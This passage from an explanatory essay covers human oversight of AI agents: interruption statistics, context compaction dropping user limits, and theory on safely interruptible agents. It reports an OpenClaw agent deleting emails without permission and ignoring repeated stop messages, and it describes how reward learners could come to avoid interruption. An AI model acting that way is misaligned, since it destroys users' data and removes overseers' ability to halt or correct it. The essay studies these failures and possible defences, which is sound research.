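The figures fit that explanation but leave room for others. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start. The interruption rate also depends on the agent's ability, so a low rate could mean a good agent or an inattentive user. *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users, found that more capable agents needed much less correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell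 from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. None of these figures measures how many mistakes users missed, which a regulator would most need to know before dropping an approval requirement.

Independent data give a similar rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, about 69% of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. People objected about ten times as often after a turn as during one. Objecting afterwards is usually soon enough with a coding agent, because the user can discard the code before committing it, but an agent that had replanned a trip might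 already have paid for it by then.

Baumann and colleagues report that agents rarely ask for clarification, while Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. These findings can both be true because users interrupt so few turns that an agent could ask more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely.

Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and it stopped to get approval or confirmation in 11%. These stops are a good time to present a changed plan, especially to the many users who have turned off manual approval and would otherwise learn of the change only from the results. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

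### When the agent loses the user's limits

An agent can also lose a supervisor's instruction while it is working. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to suggest which emails it would archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails.

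The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that Yue also told the agent repeatedly to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer it was working on. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database describes an attempt to delete it. The explanation also comes from Yue herself, who had removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive and wondered whether she had missed one.

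In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent could list, read and delete emails, but had to wait for permission before deleting any. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but did not authorize deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

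The summary had kept the limit in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the limit. Losing the limit clearly made deletions more likely, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions where the user restated it straight after compaction.

In wider tests, mostly with open models, summaries kept an average of 17% of such limits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries kept 81% of 269 user requirements in 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. The figure is higher partly because it includes descriptions of what to build. Summaries dropped only 6% of these, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. The tests by Wang and colleagues were also harder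 in that they usually placed a single limit at the start of a very long conversation, often stitched together from unrelated sessions.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and may drop the limits on its work because it can continue without them. Supervisors who see a successful result can then miss the omission. In a test where agents rebuilt a program under three rules, such as not using the internet, summaries omitted an average of 0.5 rules when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, 1.8 when GPT-5.4 did and 2.7 when GPT-5.3-Codex did. Yet compacting more or less often made no clear difference to any model's score on the test.

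If the summary of a conversation omits a limit the user set, the agent can violate that limit whether it resumes or replans. A resumed plan to clean up the inbox looks complete without the instruction to wait, and a new plan starts from the same summary. Wang and colleagues therefore store limits separately. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and copies any limits into a register, which the system attaches to every compacted conversation. The register captured more than 90% of the limits. On two-option questions testing whether a model would respect them, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

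A working version would also need to remove limits that the user has lifted. A register is not enough for actions as serious as deletion, because an agent can disregard an instruction that is in its context. The program that runs the agent's tools can refuse to delete anything until the user approves it, whatever the summary contains.

### Can training teach an agent to avoid being stopped?

A system that learns from rewards may also learn from interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time each job takes, the average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in. The person only wanted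 to keep the robot dry, but accidentally taught it to avoid the more important job. If interruptions instead increased a robot's reward, it could learn to seek them.

Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour, separate from the task it is learning. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated overrides, it learns to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods differ in one term:

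- Q-learning: reward now + *γ* × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward now + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When a person overrides the agent, the next action is the forced one, which Sarsa includes in its estimate and Q-learning does not.

In a small example from the paper, one option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step. A second gives 1 at every step but passes through a state where the operator may force an action that earns no reward. With *γ* at 0.5 and no interruptions, the first option is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75. An agent that accounts for interruptions therefore chooses the first option and avoids the state where the operator could intervene.

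Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, unless it is changed to use the action the agent would have chosen instead of the forced one. The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. The bias from interruptions disappears only in the long run, and interruptions must leave the agent enough freedom to explore. They also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealized agent in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that accept correction.

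The proofs don't cover the usual ways of training language models. Reinforcement learning for these models mostly adjusts behaviour directly, by strengthening attempts that score well, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. If developers scored every interrupted attempt as a failure, training would discourage whatever came before the interruption, which might be a mistake but might also be an honest progress report that prompted the user to step in. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding interrupted attempts is also likely to introduce a bias. Users often interrupt to correct something, so the remaining attempts would under-represent the agent's errors.

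Most deployed language models don't learn during a task, so pressing Escape to interrupt Claude Code doesn't directly teach it to avoid interruptions in later sessions. That risk arises when developers train a later model on such sessions or interrupt agents during training.

The theory also assumes that the interruption works. In the paper, the override replaces the agent's action whether or not the agent would have agreed. Cancelling a tool call from outside the model is similar, but a typed "stop" works only if the model obeys it. Yue sent typed messages, but she needed a control that didn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

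Planned pauses raise a different problem, because an agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it has no reason to save its notes or avoid starting a payment just before a nightly shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to accept scheduled interruptions and prepare its current tasks for them, which they suggest may require a completely different solution.
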